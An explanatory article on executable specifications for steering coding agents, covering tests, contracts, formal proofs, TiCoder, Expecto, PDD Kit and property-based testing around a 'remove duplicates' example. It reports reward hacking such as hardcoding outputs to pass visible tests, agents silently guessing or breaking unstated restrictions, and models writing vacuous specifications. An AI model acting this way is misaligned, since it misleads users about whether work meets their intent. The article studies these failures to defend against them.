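# Executable specifications as a way to tell coding agents what is wanted

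## What an executable specification is and what problem it addresses

An executable specification states what a program must do in a form that a machine can check against the program, by running it or by proof. The most familiar kind is the automated test. Programmers have used tests and more demanding kinds of specification for decades, but coding agents have made them more important. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little supervision. The person in charge of it usually states the task in ordinary language, which provides no mechanical way to check whether the resulting code does what they wanted, even if it runs without errors.

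Take the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4] it can mean "keep one copy of each number", which gives [1,2,3,4], or "drop every number that occurs more than once", which gives [1,3,4]. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a position article from Microsoft Research, prints the code that a language model typically writes in response:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
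    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

A Python dictionary cannot hold the same key twice, so this function keeps the first copy of each number and discards the rest. The function is sensible, but it is wrong for anyone who wanted [1,3,4]. The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises for language models. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) points out that the programmer behind the exercise intended this less common reading.

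Intent means what the person asking for the software wants it to do, stated or not. Lahiri calls the difference between intent and what the program does the "intent gap". One failure of this kind is a silent misreading, in which the agent picks an interpretation the user did not have in mind and delivers the code without mentioning that there was a choice.

Agents seldom ask for clarification when their instructions are unclear or incomplete. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and made parts of the instructions vague or deleted them. They ran five models in four harnesses (a harness is the software that feeds a model its context and executes its commands). Success fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 25.0% with an ambiguous goal. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification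 in 8.5–10.7% of the runs with defective instructions, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%. The drop in success overstates the harm a little, since nobody answered the questions and a run that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. When the instructions omitted a restriction, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every finished run broke a restriction that the user had in mind and had not stated.

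Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, saw similar behaviour in operations work such as deleting old branches or rolling back releases. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Neither study had agents write small functions, so the percentages do not transfer to ordinary coding, though agents probably guess there too. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) suggest in *ClarEval* that agents guess partly because the usual coding benchmarks score a single reply to a self-contained problem, which rewards a good guess.

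The other failure is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Suppose the user supplies one test, that `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` returns `[1,3,4]`. A function that returns `[1,3,4]` for every input passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent works until the tests pass, but a finite set of tests covers only some of the program's behaviour and so only stands in for the user's goal. It looks for reward hacking with held-out tests, which the agent never sees, and reports a gap between results on the visible and held-out tests even for the strongest models.

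So the same test exposes the misreading, because code that returns [1,2,3,4] fails it, and also gives the agent a target narrower than the goal.

### Specification and verification

A specification states what should be true of a program, and verification checks that it is. Lahiri insists on the distinction because verification tools need a specification to check against and cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong. If the user wanted [1,3,4] but the specification describes [1,2,3,4], even a flawless proof will certify the wrong function.

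A plain-language requirements document is a specification in the everyday sense, but it is not executable, however structured it is. For example, GitHub's Spec Kit organises an agent's work around written requirements, and Lahiri acknowledges that this makes it easier to trace code back to its purpose. But no program can check code against the sentence "the function shall remove duplicate values" and return a definite yes or no. A second language model could compare the document with the code and assess whether they match, but it would also have to choose how to interpret the sentence.

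Better drafting can remove only some ambiguities. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) treats an agent's prompt as effectively a software requirement, and lists the ambiguities that research on requirements has found most consequential. They concern coordination (in "delete old files and folders", must the folders be old?), reference (in "copy the list into the report and sort it", what is "it"?) and attachment (in "log errors from users with details", do the details belong to the errors or the users?). An editor can fix all of these. "Remove duplicates" has a different kind of ambiguity, which lies in the ordinary meaning of the phrase and which even a careful reader may never notice.

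*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) puts "structured specification" one step before "executable constraint" in a progression from natural intent to formal specification. That step can be small. If a structured specification includes the line "[1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4]", someone only has to copy it into a test file.

### Four levels of checkable specification

Lahiri arranges checkable specifications by how much of the wanted behaviour they can pin down, and tests pin down the least. A test specifies the expected output for one input, and the machine runs the function on that input and compares. A test takes a minute to write in any programming language, and a single well-chosen one is enough to rule out the wrong reading of "remove duplicates". But the test above gives no assurance about any other list, such as [5,5] or the empty list, and a hundred more tests would cover only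 a hundred more lists.

A run-time contract (Lahiri's term is "code contract") replaces the example with a rule. It consists of preconditions, which must hold before a function runs, and postconditions, which the function must guarantee when it returns. For the reading that gives [1,3,4], Lahiri's postcondition takes two lines of Python, shown here with a different variable name:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(item) == 1 for item in result)
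assert all(item in result for item in numbers if numbers.count(item) == 1)
```

The upper line requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, and the lower line requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. The program evaluates both whenever the function returns, so the check covers every list the function processes in use, including lists nobody thought to test. The check takes computing time, and here it can take longer than the function itself because `count` rescans the whole list for each element. It also detects a violation only after the function has produced a bad result.

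Logical contracts express the same kind of rule in a language that has a verifier, a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification for every permitted input. In Dafny, one such language, a postcondition for the running example could be:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1
```

That is, an integer x is in the result exactly when it occurs once in the input. The verifier checks this line without executing it. It works from the text of the function and passes the logical questions to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A successful proof shows, before the program has run, that the postcondition holds for lists of any length. This requires a more elaborate specification and more specialised tools. Logical contracts often contain quantifiers such as `forall`, recursive definitions, and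 "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof. A computer cannot always evaluate these directly, which makes it harder to test on an example whether the specification means what its writer thinks.

The most complete specifications let a compiler generate the code from them. This requires a domain-specific language, a notation for one kind of program. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which language models read the prose of internet standards and write descriptions of message formats in a language called 3D, using automatically generated tests as feedback. Another tool, EverParse, then turns each description into a C or Rust parser that provably matches it. The system has produced parsers for 20 network formats. Nobody has to check a separately written program, and the guarantee covers every input, but experts must first build the language and its compiler for one narrow domain. A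 3D description can also misstate the standard, and EverParse will then generate a parser that matches the description but not the standard.

The levels work together, since tests can show that a postcondition is wrong, and a postcondition can guide the search for the intermediate facts that a proof needs. Property-based tests and refinement types also fit this scheme. A property-based test checks a general rule, much like a run-time contract does, but on many automatically generated inputs before the software goes into use. A refinement type uses a logical condition to narrow an ordinary type, for example to integers greater than zero. A tool checks it without running the program, as with a logical contract.

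### Sound, complete, faithful and vacuous specifications

How much a passed check shows about the code depends on the specification being checked. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct implementation and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. It is faithful if it means the same as the whole request. It is vacuous if it rules out almost nothing, so that wrong code satisfies it. The extreme case is the specification `true`, which, as Endres and colleagues observe, any program satisfies.

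The running example shows how easily a reasonable-looking specification can fall short. Given the ambiguous exercise, GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading. One requires the output to have exactly as many distinct numbers as the input, and the other is the same as the first line of Lahiri's pair. The table shows the results of applying both to six possible outputs for the input [1,2,3,2,4].

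| Output | Equally many distinct numbers | Each output number occurs once in the input | Lahiri's two lines together |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4] | passes | fails | fails |
| [1,3,4] | fails | passes | passes |
| [1,2,3,2,4] (unchanged) | passes | fails | fails |
| [] | fails | passes | passes only if no number occurs once, so fails here |
| [1,1,3,4] | fails | passes | passes |
| [4,3,1] | fails | passes | passes |

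If the user wanted [1,3,4], the rule about distinct numbers is unsound because it rejects the right answer. It is also too weak for the other reading, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The rule in the middle column is sound but far from complete, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Lahiri's pair rejects that function but still accepts [1,1,3,4], which is wrong.

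The last row is harder to judge because whether [4,3,1] is acceptable depends on whether the user cares about order, which the request does not mention. If the user does care, the pair is under-specified, meaning it leaves out something the user wanted. If the user does not, adding a rule about order would make the specification unsound. Researchers can estimate soundness and completeness with tests and deliberately altered programs, but only the user can answer a question like this.

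Requiring that `result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]` would close every gap, but the right-hand side is itself an implementation. For a function this small, the complete specification is about as long as the program, and a person who cannot judge the program will not find the specification much easier to judge.

### Why agents raise the stakes

The ideas are much older than language models. In the 1960s and 1970s, Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra worked out how to reason about programs using preconditions and postconditions. Meyer built these into the programming language Eiffel and used them to determine which code was at fault (*Applying "Design by Contract"*, 1992). A broken precondition means the bug is in the calling code, while a broken postcondition means it is in the routine. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) let programmers state general laws,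 such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original. It tested each law on 100 random inputs and printed a counterexample if it found one. The solver Z3 (2008) and the languages Dafny (2010) and Verus (2023) then automated much of the proving.

Human review has been another safeguard, and agents strain it by producing so many changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across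 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, AI-written pull requests typically got human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. He, Agarwal and colleagues found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. This suggests that at the company they studied, the overall load on reviewers mattered more than whether AI wrote a given change.

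Lahiri concludes that where people skip review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check code against intent, and adds that the models that write the code can also draft the specifications. "Only" is too strong, because AI reviewers are another option. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers came to cover about 84% of pull requests, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that share would not reflect defects that nobody had noticed yet, such as a silent misreading of the request. An AI reviewer that has only the original request must guess what it means, as the code's author did.

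Lahiri's case depends on people finding a specification easier to judge than code. This is doubtful when the specification is a page of logical formulas, but very plausible when it is a single test, because a user who sees [1,3,4] next to [1,2,3,4] can pick the right one in seconds without reading any Python.

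## Settling what the user meant before code is written

A user can settle what "remove duplicates" means by choosing between [1,3,4] and [1,2,3,4], but someone has to think of offering that choice. The user probably never noticed that the request had two readings, and an agent that has already picked one has no reason to mention the other. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, looks for such questions automatically by having a language model write many versions of the program and searching for inputs on which their outputs differ.

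### How TiCoder chooses a question

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how TiCoder works on a single function. The user supplies a description and the function's name and parameters. The model writes a set of candidate programs and, separately, a set of candidate tests, each with an input and an expected output. Any of these programs or tests may be wrong. TiCoder runs every test on every program and counts how many programs pass each test and how many fail it. The test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger. A test that splits the programs in half scores 1, and one that they all pass or all fail scores 0. TiCoder asks the user about the highest-scoring test, because when the split is even, either answer eliminates about half the programs.

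Suppose the model returns four programs for "remove duplicates" and proposes three tests.

| Candidate program | [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | [5,5] gives [] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each number | passes | passes | fails |
| Keeps one copy of each number and sorts the result | passes | passes | fails |
| Keeps only the numbers that occur once | passes | fails | passes |
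| Drops a number only if it equals the one just before it | passes | fails | fails |
| Score of the test | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

TiCoder prompts the user to confirm or reject that `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` should return `[1,2,3,4]`. A user who wanted `[1,3,4]` answers "no", and TiCoder discards the two programs that return `[1,2,3,4]`. The test on `[5,5]` now splits the remaining two programs evenly, so TiCoder presents it next. The user answers "yes", which leaves only the right program. TiCoder returns it with the approved test, which the user can rerun whenever an agent changes the code.

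The user can also answer "undefined" when the function was never meant to handle the input, such as a negative number given to a square-root function. TiCoder cannot discard anything after that answer, so the question is wasted. Fakhoury and colleagues give an example in which the top-ranked test called a function on an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score, which was 0.73. The benchmark's own solution also crashes on an empty list, so the correct answer was "undefined".

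In another version of TiCoder, the user types the right output instead of just rejecting a wrong one. This is more work for the user, but in the example above, typing [1,3,4] would eliminate all three wrong programs in one round.

### What the TiCoder user study found

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions on 15 Python programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri's later article calls them professional developers. The three short exercises came from MBPP, a benchmark of beginner-level Python problems. One was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list that should start at 0. For each exercise, the researchers prepared four faulty programs by GPT-3.5 and a correct solution, and participants had to say which program was right, if any. Each participant did one exercise with no help, one after judging two proposed tests, and one after typing the outputs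 for two tests. In the last two cases, TiCoder removed the programs that conflicted with the participant's answers.

Participants answered correctly 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time after judging tests. When they had to type the outputs, they reached 64%, which was not significantly different from 40%. Both versions reduced reported mental load, from 45 points out of 100 to 28 and 30. The average time also fell, from 328 seconds to 284 and 254, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

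The exercise about the missing number suggests why typing outputs worked less well. When TiCoder proposed that the answer for [1,2,4,6] was 0, everyone agreed. When it left the answer blank, half the participants typed 3. The proposed answer may have reminded them of the rule about 0, or people may tend to agree with whatever they see. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. In a different exercise, however, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them. One wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers consider an option to skip a question essential.

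The rise from 40% to 84% is large, but each figure is based on only 15 attempts. Part of the gain also comes from the study's design, because the researchers picked tests that would remove one or two of the five programs, leaving fewer to inspect for anyone who judged the tests correctly. More importantly, they told participants what each function should do, so the study measured how well people recognise code that meets a known goal. It did not test whether a question from TiCoder makes users notice an ambiguity in their own request, which is the harder problem with "remove duplicates".

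For a larger evaluation, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with the benchmark's reference solution, which always answers correctly. On MBPP, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes-or-no question and to 83.7% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first question. According to the paper's abstract, the average gain is 46 percentage points when users can supply outputs for up to five tests, but the results for the individual models average only about 33. The gains ranged from 35 to 54 points for the older models and from 16 to 22 for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Today's models would probably gain still less on such exercises, since they write fewer faulty programs for TiCoder to weed out. It is still worth asking about ambiguous requests, because being better at programming doesn't help a model know which reading the user had in mind.

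### Disagreements that sampling misses

TiCoder can detect a difference between two readings only if its candidate programs include at least one for each. If all the candidates behave like the `dict.fromkeys` function that Lahiri calls typical, every test scores 0, so TiCoder does not rank the revealing test on [1,2,3,2,4] above the useless one on [1,2,3]. If it happens to present the revealing test anyway, the user's "no" eliminates every candidate, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

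For 12.6% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark, GPT-4 did not produce any correct program in 100 attempts, so no series of questions could have led to one. Drawing candidates from several models, or asking a model to list other readings before it writes any code, would probably help, but models trained on similar text are likely to share some assumptions.

The tests have to be varied too. A user might want one copy of each number in the original order. If they answer "yes" to the question about [1,2,3,2,4], the program that preserves the order and the program that sorts both remain. None of the three tests separates them, although an input such as [3,1,3] would. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, reports that TiCoder's first proposed test matched the intended behaviour for 61%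 of MBPP problems and 73% of HumanEval problems. Within ten proposals, TiCoder had produced a matching test for 87% and 96% of them, respectively. Rejected tests still eliminate wrong programs, but a user who approves none has no positive example to keep.

It is also unclear how many questions are worth asking the user. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing asking the user a few targeted questions with having them approve every test, to see how many wrong expected outputs go unnoticed when the user is interrupted less.

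### Asking in ordinary language

An agent could ask the user directly, "If a number occurs twice, should I keep one copy or drop both?" This needs no candidate programs and works for requirements that are hard to express as an input and an output. The AM-Bench results suggest that agents seldom ask and may ask badly when they do. In *ClarEval*, Li and colleagues score agents on whether they uncover the missing requirements and on how many turns they take, since one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. They conclude that most coding agents lack systematic clarification skills. *Asking What Matters* (2026) aims to improve these skills by rewarding models for better questions.

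In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents have to ask for missing requirements. They built 100 tasks from real Upwork freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and is told to clarify the critical details. It questions a simulated client, played by a language model that has the complete requirements, then builds the software without further help. In a separate run, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants, so the researchers can measure its understanding apart from its code.

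GPT-6 Astra did best among nine models. It scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements, and its software passed all the acceptance tests in 67 of the 100 tasks. Misunderstood requirements probably caused some of the 33 failures, because a model scoring 87.5% could still misunderstand at least one requirement in many tasks, and a single failed test fails a task. Models that scored higher on the questions also tended to produce better software (the correlation was 0.89), though stronger models would probably do better at both anyway.

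The simulated client is also unusually helpful because it knows every requirement and a separate supervisor agent checks its replies for accuracy before the coding agent sees them. Real clients may not know what they want until later. In the original Upwork conversations where requirements came up after the initial request, 69% of those requirements appeared, on average, in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. That is a good reason to ask early, but nearly a third came up later, when an agent that asks all its questions at the start might already have built the wrong thing.

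Someone still has to turn a reply such as "drop both" into a test or rule before a program can check the code against it.

### Turning prose into formal statements

In several systems, a language model writes the rule. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses one to translate a description piece by piece into a notation based on Dafny's specification language. The paper's example is a puzzle about a rectangular depot with walls in some of its cells. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must determine whether a single bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it.

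Expecto begins by outlining the requirements. If the program answers "possible", it must give a valid position where a bomb destroys all the walls. If it answers "impossible", no such position may exist. At this stage, "valid position" and "destroys all the walls" are just names with English descriptions. Expecto then defines each formally, adding smaller definitions where needed, such as what counts as a wall. Lee and Heo reason that a model makes fewer mistakes on a series of small definitions than on one long formula.

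The small steps also let Expecto catch errors early. After each definition, it uses an SMT solver to check the unfinished specification against the user's examples, allowing terms not yet defined to have any meaning. Suppose the model numbers rows and columns from 0, as programmers usually do, and requires a valid row to be at least 0 and less than the number of rows. One of the puzzle's examples has a single-cell depot with the bomb in row 1, column 1. The definition allows only row 0 in that depot, so the example fails whatever "destroys all the walls" is later defined to mean. Expecto rejects the definition and reports the conflict to the model, which tries again.

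On two sets of programming exercises, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as systems that request the whole specification at once. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, it produced three to seven times as many correct specifications that detected a bug.

Expecto does not ask the user anything, however, so it can resolve an ambiguity only if the examples cover it. Given the example that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4], its solver would reject a specification for the wrong reading of "remove duplicates". Given only that [1,2,3] stays [1,2,3], it would accept either reading, and the model would choose one without the user knowing. Competition puzzles come with careful statements and worked examples, which many everyday requests lack. The tests a user approves in TiCoder could supply Expecto with the missing examples.

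3DGen, the system that produced verified parsers for 20 network formats, had even better material to work from, because the people who write internet standards want strangers to be able to build compatible software from the text alone. Lahiri distinguishes "autoformalization", which translates a complete text into logic, from "intent formalization", which starts from an incomplete request and focuses on the points most likely to cause misunderstanding. He presents 3DGen as intent formalization, but by his definitions it looks closer to autoformalization. Its 20 parsers are good evidence that models can turn a detailed document into a formal description, but not much evidence about how models handle requests whose missing details exist only in the user's head. Even when the problem is written down, it is hard to know whether the translation is right. *AuXSpec* (2026), a newer system for the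 proof language Lean, treats this as the central question.

### Plans that bind the agent

Programmers who want to settle requirements before coding more often use a plain-language kit. In Spec Kit, according to GitHub's documentation, work proceeds from a specification to a plan, a list of tasks, and then code. Each phase before the code produces a text document that gives the agent context for the next one. Microsoft (2025) explains that code is a poor medium for negotiating requirements because an implementation is hard to undo. Changing a sentence in a plan takes almost no effort, and everyone on the team can read the plan.

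But the agent can depart from the plan. Even when a model's instructions include tests, its code may not pass them. Fakhoury and colleagues put all the grading tests in GPT-4's prompt and told it to write code that passed them. With one attempt per problem, it succeeded on 80.9% of MBPP problems and 70.4% of HumanEval problems. A current model would do better, and an agent that can run the tests would do better still, but an agent cannot run a plain-language plan.

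GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype that GitHub's research group developed with Microsoft Research, is meant to make the plan binding. It works inside Chopin, an environment where a team and its agents write a plan together. PDD Kit reads the existing code and presents the questions a careful reviewer would ask on "decision cards". In the running example, one question might be whether a number that occurs twice should be kept once or removed entirely. PDD Kit records the answers in an "intent artifact", a document that links the formal specification to what the team meant, and two reviewers must approve the result.

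Where possible, parts of the artifact become preconditions and postconditions in Verus, a language for proving properties of Rust programs. The coding agent writes the program, and Verus checks a proof that it meets these conditions. PDD Kit uses tests to check parts that can't be proved, such as a cryptography library from another company, and it labels each result with the kind of evidence behind it. A language model also looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the team decides how to resolve the contradiction.

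GitHub Next requires human approval because a model that writes its own specification tends to produce a vacuous one that is easy to prove. It calls this problem "vibe verification".

Approving the intent does not fully solve this problem, because reviewers approve the intent while Verus checks a translation of it. One of GitHub Next's examples of intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" (a token is the digital pass a user receives after logging in). A correct postcondition could be `token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin`, meaning that if the token is an admin token, the account is an admin account. Swapping the two sides would make it mean that every admin account gets an admin token. A program that gave admin tokens to everybody would satisfy the swapped version, and Verus would accept the proof. A reviewer who had read only the English sentence could not notice the mistake. The search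 for gaps might catch it, but that search depends on a language model's judgement, as the translation did.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works in practice. *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), Le Fil IA's machine-written summary of Microsoft Research's announcement, reports that the team tried the kit on the login code of a demonstration shop, where Verus revealed existing bugs and the developer reviewed only the intent. Login rules are a favourable case because people can state them exactly. The demonstration also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many misreadings the decision cards prevented.

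### Whether people can judge a formal statement

Programmers are bad at judging formal conditions by reading them. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a postcondition that a language model had written as a Python assertion, and judged whether the postcondition described the function correctly. They judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

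One assertion discussed in the paper shows how easily an error slips past. The function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and the model wrote:

```python
if result:
    assert any(abs(a - b) < threshold for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

Here `result` is the function's answer. The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values rather than positions, so it also skips two equal numbers at different places in the list. As a result, the assertion rejects the correct answer, `True`, for [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5. It also checks nothing when the function returns `False`, so a function that always returned `False` would pass.

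English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate explanations of the postcondition led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and they raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. This is worrying for any tool that shows reviewers a model's paraphrase of a formal specification. Kaufman and Murali are more optimistic about completeness, because participants gave higher ratings to postconditions that could detect more bugs. But the correlation was only 0.18, so the ratings would be a poor guide to what a specification leaves out.

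GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions, and the researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, so the experiment does not show how often a current model gets a postcondition wrong. Better models would make fewer errors, but people would be no better at spotting those that remain. Participants also compared each postcondition with a function that they could see and had to assume was correct. A user has only an idea of what the function should do, which may make the judgement harder.

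*SpecSyn* (2026) reports a more favourable result from students who rated 70 pairs of functions and specifications, some from its own system and some from other sources. They rated the system's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing its intended behaviour. But these ratings may not show whether the students judged the specifications correctly, since Kaufman and Murali's participants felt just as sure about the postconditions they misjudged.

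Concrete tests seem easier to judge than formal statements, although no study here compares the two directly. In the examples that Fakhoury and colleagues describe, every participant who saw a proposed output judged it correctly. A tool could therefore show reviewers a few inputs and outputs that a formal statement accepts or rejects. Many people would overlook `if a != b` in such a statement, but few would accept an example in which two identical numbers are not close together.

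## Stating intent as property-based tests

A user who confirms that [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4] has specified the output for only one list. A property-based test states a rule, such as "every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input", and a library generates lists to look for one that breaks it. The usual Python library is Hypothesis, which its author released in 2015 to bring QuickCheck's style of testing to more programmers, according to Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019).

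### The parts of a property-based test

The property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. A generator produces the inputs, and an oracle looks at each input and the program's output and decides whether the property holds there. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal as

for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

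where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. There are usually far too many inputs to try them all, so the test checks a sample, by default 100 in Hypothesis. When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it: it tries smaller versions and keeps the smallest it can find that still fails.

For a user who wants [1,3,4], three properties of the running example could look like this:

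```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

short_lists = st.lists(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=9), max_size=10)

@given(short_lists)
def test_output_numbers_occur_once(numbers):
    assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in remove_duplicates(numbers))

@given(short_lists)
def test_single_numbers_survive(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)

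@given(short_lists)
def test_reversed_input_reverses_output(numbers):
    assert remove_duplicates(numbers[::-1]) == remove_duplicates(numbers)[::-1]
```

The generator, `short_lists`, produces lists of up to ten digits, and each `assert` is an oracle. The tests about numbers that occur once restate Lahiri's two-line postcondition. The reversal test checks order by requiring that reversing the input also reverses the output. A program that sorts its output fails this test, and so does a function that returns [1,3,4] for every input.

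Here is a wrong program that an agent could plausibly write. It walks through the list, adds a number it has not kept yet, and removes a number it meets again:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    result = []
    for x in numbers:
        if x in result:
            result.remove(x)
        else:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

This code gives the right answer for [1,2,3,2,4], [5,5] and [1,2,3], so it would pass all three as example tests. But a number that occurs three times is added, removed and added again, so the result wrongly includes it. Hypothesis might first find this bug with [7,0,7,3,7] and would then shrink the list to [0,0,0], which makes the bug much easier to see.

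Properties can also miss a mistake that one example would catch:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return [x for x in reversed(numbers) if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

This program turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [4,3,1]. It passes all three property tests, including the one about reversal, because reversing its input reverses its output. If the user wants the original order, the program fails the example whose expected output is [1,3,4].

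*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a small experiment. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests and example tests for 16 HumanEval exercises whose official solutions have bugs on unusual inputs. Each kind of test caught the bug in 11 exercises, and together they caught it in 13. Each kind therefore caught only two bugs that the other missed, which is too few to show which bugs suit which kind of test. The researchers removed tests with wrong expected outputs or wrong properties before counting, so a user who ran everything the model wrote would get more false alarms.

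### Common kinds of property

Thinking of a good property is often the hardest part, but a few patterns fit many programs.

A round-trip test performs an operation, reverses it, and checks that the result matches the original input. For example, encoding a message and then decoding it should give back the message. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) describes an agent that applied this idea to a function in an Amazon cloud toolkit. The function splits a dictionary into chunks, so joining the chunks should restore the dictionary, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly.

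An invariant is a condition that every output must meet. The same agent tested a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has no negative values, and found that rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative numbers. A metamorphic property compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. The reversal test above is one example. Another is that a scheduled job marked `@weekly` should run at the same times as one marked `0 0 * * 0`, since the manual describes them as equivalent. Neither test requires knowing the right output for any particular input.

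A property can also compare the program with a simple reference. For the running example, the reference could be `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`, which would be too slow for a list of a million numbers but is fine for checking a faster version on short lists. This property catches both wrong programs above. The reference can also come from elsewhere in the same software. PostgreSQL, a database server, has a function that returns the nth value in a group of rows. An agent in Naziri and colleagues' study requested the whole group in the same query, picked out the nth value itself, and found a case where its answer differed from the function's.

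In a sample of 500 tests from that agent, 54% checked a condition on a single result, 21% checked a relation between two runs, 19% compared the result with an independent implementation, and 3.5% checked a round trip.

### Why a rare failing input may never turn up

Suppose a share p of the inputs from a generator triggers a bug. If the test draws n inputs independently, the probability that it misses the bug is (1−p)^n.

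| Inputs that trigger the bug | Missed with 100 inputs | Missed with 1,000 | Missed with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each input has probability p of exposing a bug, a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3/p inputs, as a rule of thumb. But it is often easier to increase p than to run more inputs. For the program that keeps numbers occurring three times, a list of ten random digits contains some digit at least three times about 60% of the time, so a handful of lists is enough. If the generator instead picks each number from −1,000 to 1,000, this happens in about 3 lists per 100,000, and a run of 100 lists would miss the bug 99.7% of the time. Hypothesis adapts its search and does not draw all values with equal probability, so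 these figures are only a rough guide to its behavior, but the choice of range can still determine whether a test is useful.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents make this choice. The researchers put 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and gave agents the documentation. They designed the bugs so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. An agent got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed with the bug in place and passed without it. When told to cover the documentation with property-based tests, the eight models in the main evaluation found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, added later, found 81.2%.

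Most of the failures that Jing and colleagues examined under this prompt came from the generator. In 31%, its range left out the values that mattered. In another 31%, the agent used Hypothesis's `assume` command, which discards inputs that do not meet a condition, and discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested lookups in a sorted list only with values that were not in the list, but the bug affected values that were in it. The equivalent mistake in the running example would be to discard lists with repeated numbers, because no test could then check whether `remove_duplicates` removes anything.

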